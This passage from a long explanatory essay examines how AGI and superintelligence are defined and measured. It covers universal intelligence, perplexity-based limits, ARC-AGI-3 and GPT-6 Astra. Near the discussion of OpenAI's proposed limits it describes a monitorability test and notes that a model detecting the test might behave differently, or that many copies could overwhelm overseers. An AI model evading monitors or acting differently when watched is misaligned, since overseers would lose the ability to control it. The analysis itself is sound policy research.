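Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind now also use organisations for comparison, describing superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This is a stricter standard than outperforming every individual. No single engineer could design an airliner, so a system might outperform each engineer at their own speciality and still be unable to replace an aircraft manufacturer. Such a system could be a superintelligence by Google DeepMind's 2023 definition but not by the 2026 one.

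### Bostrom's three forms and Manheim's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name. Under this definition, a superintelligence far exceeds today's best human thinkers in many broad areas of thought. Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence is just like a human mind but faster.
- A collective superintelligence combines large numbers of smaller intelligences, which perform far better together than any of them could alone.
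- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

David Manheim used these forms in 2024 to criticise the public description of OpenAI's scale as a set of benchmarks for "human-level" AI. He argued that its upper stages describe superintelligence. An AI organisation (Stage 5) would presumably consist of many agents, which would make it a collective superintelligence. An AI that invents things people have not (Stage 4) might be a quality superintelligence, though Manheim admitted that "vastly" is very hard to quantify. He thought even Stage 2 arguably describes superintelligence, because a machine that solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate does so far faster and already remembers more about more subjects.

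For Stage 5, the strength of the objection depends on the size of the organisation, which OpenAI doesn't specify. An AI system that did all the work of a large car manufacturer would far exceed any individual, but one that did the work of a three-person flower shop would not.

The objection is weaker for Stage 4. Ordinary people invent things every day, so an AI inventor is superintelligent only if it is much better than the best human inventors. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably meets that standard in mathematics, since the best mathematicians had failed to find one for more than 160 years. But Bostrom's definition requires meeting it in many fields.

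Manheim allowed that OpenAI might have meant systems only as capable as people or human organisations. In the short wording of the stages, "human-level" describes only the problem-solving of Stage 2. The label is misleading mainly when people apply it to the whole scale.

### Does working faster count?

Suppose an AI system could do everything a doctoral student does, but a hundred times as fast. It would finish a four-year doctorate in about 15 days. Whether it outperforms students depends on the test's time limit, which Google DeepMind's scale doesn't specify. With no limit, the system would tie with a typical student, who would eventually reach the same result, but with a limit of one month it would beat every student in the world.

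Bostrom would count this system as superintelligent if it were equally fast at everything else, which is sensible for many purposes. A company that could do a century of research in a year would leave its competitors far behind. But he was describing a mind that differs from a human one only in speed, and the models Manheim meant differ in other ways too. A person with a hundred years to work on a problem would learn from each failure. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so running it faster would have allowed more attempts without it learning much from them.

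Pocket calculators are also much faster than people at arithmetic. Speed is enough only if a system can already do nearly everything people can, which Stage 2 doesn't require.

Many copies of a system that can do all this might also form a collective superintelligence, even if no single copy became cleverer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient methods together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If that continued for a decade, companies could run about ten billion copies of a model for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The copies would still need to divide up the work and catch each other's mistakes, which human organisations often find difficult.

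### Why a percentile scale stops at 100

No system can outperform more than 100% of the people it is compared with, so a percentile scale ends there. If one chess program narrowly beats the world champion and another beats that program in every game, both are Superhuman on Google DeepMind's scale. Chess programmers can still rank the two by having them play each other. Most work, such as giving tax advice, is not a contest, so AI systems that do it can't be ranked this way.

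Showing that a system outperforms everyone is also hard. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 accountants chosen at random, and the system beats them all. The evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of accountants are better than the system, but in a profession of a million that could still be about 3,000 people. They would have to find the best accountants and test those, and accountancy has no world championship, as chess does, to identify them.

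Another Google DeepMind group compared its Gemini models with people using standard deviations, a scale with no upper limit. If human scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. An evaluator could score one system at 8 and another at 12, but no person has ever scored that high, so the evaluator couldn't use human data to judge what the difference of four means.

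Some tasks have no human baseline. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals by analysing their calls. They reason that such a system would by definition outperform all humans, since people can't do these things.

This makes the top rating too easy to earn. If no person can understand dolphins, a program outperforms all of humanity whether it correctly interprets 3 calls in 100 or 97. Above the Emerging level, the scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, which doesn't help here because no adult has it. For tasks like these, evaluators need a standard based on the task itself, such as the share of calls a program interprets correctly.

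### A scale without a human ceiling

Legg and Hutter had already designed a measure that doesn't use people as its standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be a person or a machine.
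- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to the agent's actions with new information and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with a cap on the total reward.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there.
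- Υ(π) is the agent's score, called its universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, nobody can take an equally weighted average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose to give simple environments more weight. They based this on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is preferable.

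Suppose only two environments exist. In a copying game, the agent repeats symbols, and the shortest program for the game is 2 bits long. In a route-finding game, the agent crosses a maze, and the shortest program is 4 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are 1/4 and 1/16. A person who earns 0.9 in the copying game and 0.5 in the maze scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/16, or about 0.256. The last column of the table shows the result if the two program lengths are swapped.

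| Agent | Reward for copying | Reward for route-finding | Score if copying is simpler | Score if route-finding is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.181 |
| Copying specialist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.113 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Perfect player | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The all-rounder and the perfect player both do at least as well as the person in each game, yet they get different scores. A percentile scale couldn't separate them if no person did better than either of them. The full measure also has a maximum, but it is set by AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, rather than by human performance. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still think of intelligence this way, and place human-level AGI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends in "Universal AI".

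Nobody can calculate the score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes this to the halting problem, which is that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, some of which might run forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is unsuitable for testing real systems directly and looks for a practical substitute.

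*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids the problem by using a finite list of tasks. It multiplies the agent's performance on each task by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can calculate that, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, just as Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten equally weighted domains.

The other main objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew this. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, which doesn't matter for many uses of K. But K is an exponent in their formula, so a difference of only 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example, the copying specialist beats the person on one machine and loses badly on the other.

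In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter, who co-invented the measure, concluded that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective". According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Choosing a "natural" machine doesn't solve the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a simple program can translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

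Some comparisons give the same result on both machines. The all-rounder beats the person on each because it does at least as well in every game and better in one. But AI systems tend to have uneven abilities, so their rank relative to people can depend on the machine.

The weights also make the measure least informative about the most capable systems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 1/10^30 of the weight. A superintelligence would presumably be most impressive at complicated tasks, such as designing a drug or managing a power grid, but these would barely affect its score.

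*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure, which seems right. A scientist may have good reason to prefer a simple explanation of a disease, but that doesn't mean curing simple diseases takes more intelligence.

### Questions too hard for anyone to answer

A related test from October 2026 does produce numbers. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, asked twelve AI models to continue sequences that follow a hidden rule, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The examiner starts with the rule and so knows the answer even if no person or model can work it out.

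Each question's difficulty, measured in bits, has two parts. The first is how low a probability a language model assigns to the rule's description, given the start of the sequence. The second is the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to apply the rule. Each extra bit doubles the estimated search, so a question that is ten bits harder takes about a thousand times as much. The models did worse as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Hernández-Orallo reports a window of about 190 bits beyond the strongest model.

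This is probably the closest anyone has come to a usable scale that doesn't stop at human ability, but it still depends on a reference machine. Hernández-Orallo uses a language model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model's training on human writing determines which rules count as simple, so using a different model could change the difficulty ratings. The test also covers only one kind of problem, so a system could break every record on it and still be useless for other work, such as work in a hotel.

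### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

The lack of an agreed scale above human level became a practical problem on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes's 2026 comment on the post). To go past each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

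Their argument applies even if the AI has good aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But they didn't set a first limit, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that they didn't name anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", which is a fair description until someone supplies a number and a way to check it.

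OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

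Pachocki's reasoning resembles the theory behind Legg and Hutter's measure. A good predictor can also compress text well, which requires finding patterns in the text. Unlike universal intelligence, perplexity is something a company can calculate, and it has no ceiling at human performance.

But loss misses much of what makes recent models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss measures a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of capabilities.

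| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model on the index. Kaplan also warns that developers could change the number by training or testing a model differently, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

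The same gap appears over time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The blog still describes perplexity as highly useful as one measure among several, because the figures have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

A better measure of loss still wouldn't show how far a model is ahead of people. Researchers could compare the model with people at predicting the next word, but a person who does this badly may still be an excellent surgeon. Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Even if it does, nobody has a way to convert perplexity into a distance from human ability, which the proposal requires.

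The human level used for comparison can also change. Altman said the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, every improvement in AI could justify a higher limit on AI. A person allowed to use the system being tested could hand in its answers, so the system would never outperform that person. An agreement would have to specify which tools people may use in the comparison.

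OpenAI's suggestion for the first threshold avoids some of these problems. It would be based on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably track what a model is doing. Evaluators could instruct a model to attempt forbidden actions in a sealed test environment and count how many its human overseers catch. If the overseers caught 99 of 100 attempts by one model but only 70 by its successor, the successor would be harder to control, regardless of its perplexity. The test would cover only the tricks the evaluators had thought of, and a model that detected the test might behave differently elsewhere.

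Bostrom's forms of superintelligence suggest that an agreement should cover more than the model itself. Running a million copies of a model, or running it ten times faster, wouldn't change its perplexity, but it would give the people monitoring it far more to check and less time to do it. A model that passed a monitoring test as a single copy could therefore still be beyond their control in use.

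## Does GPT-6 Astra count as AGI?

GPT-6 Astra meets the loosest definition of AGI, and on one benchmark it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. The tests that would decide whether it meets several other definitions are missing. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and by 6 September two executives had claimed that AGI had arrived.

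### What the executives said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the first claim at a press briefing for the launch. In The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

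Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and the Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train it. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly had one, but that doesn't make his claim false.

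A bigger problem for Huang's claim is that it was his second such declaration of the year, by TechSpot's count. According to Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that he thought AGI had already been achieved. If he was right then, Astra can't be the model that brought AGI in September.

TNW notes that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results at the launch but did not use the term "AGI". Sam Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Huxiu found that three OpenAI executives gave different answers about the company's progress towards AGI. One said "by the end of the year", which implies that AGI hadn't arrived yet. Another said 80%, and Brockman gave his "spiritual concept" answer.

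It is unclear whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The AGI Society found none in his statement or Huang's, while TNW thinks Brockman meant systems "generally smarter than humans". That wording would still leave much undefined. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans it refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and with which tools.

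### The older tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It noted that no test is generally accepted and that several had never been run on Astra.

| Test | What the system must do | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
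| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | Make a pot of coffee in a stranger's home | No known attempt |
| Robot student test | Attend a university like a human student and earn a degree | No known attempt |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do | Not tested as a whole, weak partial results |
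| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Succeed at eight of ten tasks | Far short, on the scores reported |

Relying on earlier models' results is reasonable for the imitation game, since Astra is unlikely to be much worse at conversation than they were. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* also treats the test as one AI passed long ago. The Lovelace test is harder to interpret. Engineers usually can't explain why a large neural network produced one sentence rather than another, so a bad poem could pass on a loose reading.

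Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute the coffee test to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The test needs a robot, and Astra is software. Someone could connect Astra to a robot, but if the robot dropped the pot, it would be hard to tell whether Astra or the robot's hand caused the failure. Most current definitions of AGI leave out physical work anyway.

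A student's work is closer to what Astra can do. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. But earning a degree also takes several years of building on earlier courses and finishing projects that no exam covers.

Marcus drew up the ten tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus explains in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. None of the tasks is physical. In the first, the system starts by watching a film it hasn't seen before. Later tasks call for Pulitzer-calibre and Oscar-calibre work and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

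The AGI Society says that Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Four of the tasks are in the top group, which hardly any person can do, so a system that succeeds at eight must do at least two of these. A reader of their post complained that the prize-level tasks show much more than AGI. The complaint is fair if AGI means matching a typical adult, because nearly every adult would fail this test.

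Astra hasn't come close to succeeding at eight of the tasks. When it was released, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them, in comments reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. An unsigned summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, says Marcus credited Astra with one or two.

The best candidate is probably a mathematical task. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* describes one of Marcus's proposed achievements as converting arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can verify. Astra did this for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but converting one proof doesn't show that it can convert arbitrary ones. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the solution itself, which came from a more capable internal model.

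### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, where Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another that retains more information between requests. The model plays each game through a long series of these requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

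Playing with the standard harness is a little like playing a game with a notebook but no other memory of your earlier thoughts, so Astra used a shorthand to record the positions of objects and the moves it planned. With the second harness, it needed little step-by-step reasoning and still scored 96.7% when ARC Prize turned that reasoning off.

The 62.7% score compares Astra with other companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Any developer can use those features, so this score is closer to what a customer would get. It is also the fairer comparison with people, who can remember their recent thoughts.

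A comparison with an older model suggests that the harness was not the main reason for Astra's score, contrary to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% with the standard harness. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that an earlier OpenAI model with about that score reached roughly 38% when it could keep its reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
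|---|---|---|
| Earlier OpenAI model | 7.8% | About 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model raised the score more than changing the harness did. Changing the model added 55 points with the standard harness and about 62 with the other harness, while changing the harness added about 30 points for the older model and 37 for Astra. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% changes both at once, so it overstates how much the model improved.

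A good enough harness can also get a weaker model full marks on ARC-AGI-3. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If full marks were enough for AGI, Opus 5 in that harness would qualify too.

The comparison with people is more impressive than the score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants, whom the organisation did not select for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. With its reasoning kept between requests, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer moves than this baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could solve the games.

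Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $139 per environment even if it covered all 135 in the benchmark. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched its benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life has neither.

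This is consistent with ARC Prize's earlier use of its human data as evidence that AGI did not exist, because the test can rule AGI out but can't confirm it. A system that can't learn simple games as people do lacks something that people have, but one that learns them may still lack other abilities, such as noticing that a customer's request makes no sense.

### Results on professional work

Astra scores lower on two benchmarks that are closer to real work. OpenAI reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as close to real office processes, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. Both were the highest scores in OpenAI's table. The second-highest were Claude Fable 5.1's 31.4% on AutomationBench and Claude Opus 5's 55.5% on Agents' Last Exam.

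Huxiu concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails at long processes with vague goals. This is plausible, but the percentages alone don't prove it. A low score may only mean that a test is hard, and OpenAI's table compares Astra with other models, not with people. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be far below the level of experienced office workers if they averaged 95%, but above it if they averaged 35%.

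OpenAI also changed some of its launch figures after publication. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that five scores changed, including Astra's rate of invented facts, which went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. The changes TNW describes do not include AutomationBench or Agents' Last Exam.

Astra did less well in outside tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic importance. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall ability therefore needs to explain why Fable 5.1, which scored higher on the index, didn't qualify first.

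### The verdict under each definition

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | Yes | It attempts almost any task a user can describe | Nothing, but the models of 2023 also met it |
| Learning efficiency, as in ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, if the harness keeps its reasoning | Fewer moves than people on 96% of levels | Tests with open-ended goals |
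| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | 41.4% and 59.3% on professional tasks | Human scores and a sample of all paid work |
| Economic test (Suleyman) | Unknown | None | An attempt to turn $100,000 into $1 million |
| Psychometric profile | Probably not | Weak long-term memory | Scores in all ten domains |
| Cognitive tasks of typical people (Legg) | Unknown | Strong but uneven results | An agreed list of tasks, with human scores |
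| Any human cognitive task (Hassabis) | Almost certainly not | Many failures on professional tasks | Little that could change the verdict |

The answer for economic work is "probably not" both because of the scores and because the charter's definition includes the word "autonomous". An assistant that completes two out of five office processes and needs someone to find and repair the other three isn't highly autonomous, even if it saves the office a lot of time.

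Long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, is the hard part of meeting the psychometric definition. Astra has a partial substitute in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it can keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of the work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt.

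Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat those notes as a workaround. Brockman has the better argument when the notes work, since a doctor is no worse for reading a patient's file before each appointment. But Huxiu reports that the shorthand Astra invented for the ARC games did not carry over from one task to another. A person who had invented a useful notation would probably reuse it, and until Astra can do the same, its memory has a gap on either view.

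Legg's definition is the most difficult to judge Astra against. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. Whether such failures rule out AGI depends on how many the definition allows, and Legg's wording doesn't include a number.

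### The arguments for yes and no

The consultancy Forrester argues that GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It criticises Huang for offering no definition, but argues that independent critics make a worse mistake by moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who demands Nobel-calibre discoveries, but it doesn't explain the results on office work, which requires nothing close to superintelligence.

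Agüera y Arcas also answers yes, but he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", years before Astra.

Marcus says Astra is not AGI. Forrester quotes him replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". This is a fair objection to Huang's post, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short. Marcus relies on the ten tasks for that.

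Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first is an odd objection to a claim of human-level ability, because Goertzel is an unusually able human. The second is more serious, but Astra's mathematics counts against it. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240. According to OpenAI, Astra then helped reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years. People took part in this work, so it doesn't prove independent creativity, but it is hard to dismiss as doing familiar things quickly.

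Bach also answers no, because he expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less reading. Astra used few moves on ARC-AGI-3, but it would score very poorly on a measure that also counted everything it had read in training.

Huxiu also argues that GPT-6 Astra is not AGI, because the disagreement would have stopped if a model had really crossed the threshold. This argument is weak because people who mean different things by AGI would still disagree about a far more capable system, just as they disagreed about the much weaker models of 2023.

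Johnson doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support the claim. But that would also prevent anyone from concluding that it isn't AGI, so her argument better supports the view that the question has no single answer. Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". The researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Huxiu cites, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the turning point afterwards.

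The verdicts above fit that view. Whether Astra can learn a new kind of puzzle quickly and whether it can take over an office are questions with different answers, and people may call either ability AGI. Some answers are still better than others. A plain "AGI has arrived" suggests to most listeners that a machine can now do people's work, which is the claim with the weakest evidence.

### Have later models changed the verdict?

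OpenAI abandoned the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed, but the verdict under the economic definition stays the same because it fell short of Epoch AI's staff standard in Hong's test.

GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm with very little human help. This makes Goertzel's objection that AI lacks a creative spark hard to maintain for the newer model, at least in mathematics and computer science. The result doesn't show whether the model can remember last month's work or run an office unaided.

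## Why does a definition fixed early mislead later?

Many of the definitions people applied to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were years older than the model. Anyone who defines AGI has to guess which abilities will arrive together in a machine, based only on people and the machines that exist at the time. That guess can fail in at least five ways, each with a different remedy.

### A machine passes the test by another route

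In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might rather talk about poetry than play chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which couldn't hold a conversation, beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

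Judging ability by performance on a task works for people but, as Chollet argues, a machine can reach the same performance in a different way. Similarly, a driving examiner learns nothing about a learner's ability from watching a car park itself.

Conversation has a similar weakness as a test. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly turned users' statements into questions, yet some users felt that it understood them. The language models that had passed versions of Turing's game by 2023 can do far more than ELIZA, but the game doesn't measure the difference, because a judge who mistakes either program for a person gives it the same mark.

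The term AGI was partly a reaction to narrow tests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers used it to return to the field's original, broader goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, thought the term belittled everyone with more limited aims, and points out that work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to avoid this problem, with puzzles that a system couldn't prepare for. When OpenAI's o3 model did far better on it than earlier models, some researchers saw a breakthrough, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Hernández-Orallo was less impressed because earlier language models could solve similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words, so the benchmark may have measured how well a model reads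 pictures. A program with enough computing power might also generate every possible answer and pick the best. Chollet put o3's cost at about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and up to about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A long search would explain these costs, but they don't prove that o3 used one.

### The best systems reach the top of the scale

A test can measure the right ability and still become useless once the best systems get nearly everything right. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an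 article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

The two percentages come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Astra took the corrected version. If a third of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, and a definition from 2025 that required 90% would have been impossible to meet, however capable the AI.

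However, the errors can't explain the rise. Even if every faulty problem counted as a failure in 2025, solving 5% of the whole set would mean solving only about 7.5% of the sound problems.

A saturated test also doesn't measure how far an ability extends. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. Bloom had picked them from a public list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. So 97.6% and 3% both fairly describe how well the same model does research-level mathematics.

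The 3% is also unlikely to last. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. By mid-2025 models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 they had solved dozens of open problems. Anyone who had defined mathematical ability by one of these achievements would have needed a new definition within a few years.

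ARC Prize has had to replace its benchmark twice.

| Version | Year | Task | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares | o3 far ahead of earlier models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | 24% for the best competition entry of 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

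The 24% comes from *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Astra's two scores depend on the harness, as EconoTimes (2026) also reports. Someone who said in 2024 that AGI would arrive when AI solved ARC-AGI could only have meant the first version, but by late 2026 the same sentence could refer to any of three versions.

### Abilities do not all rise together

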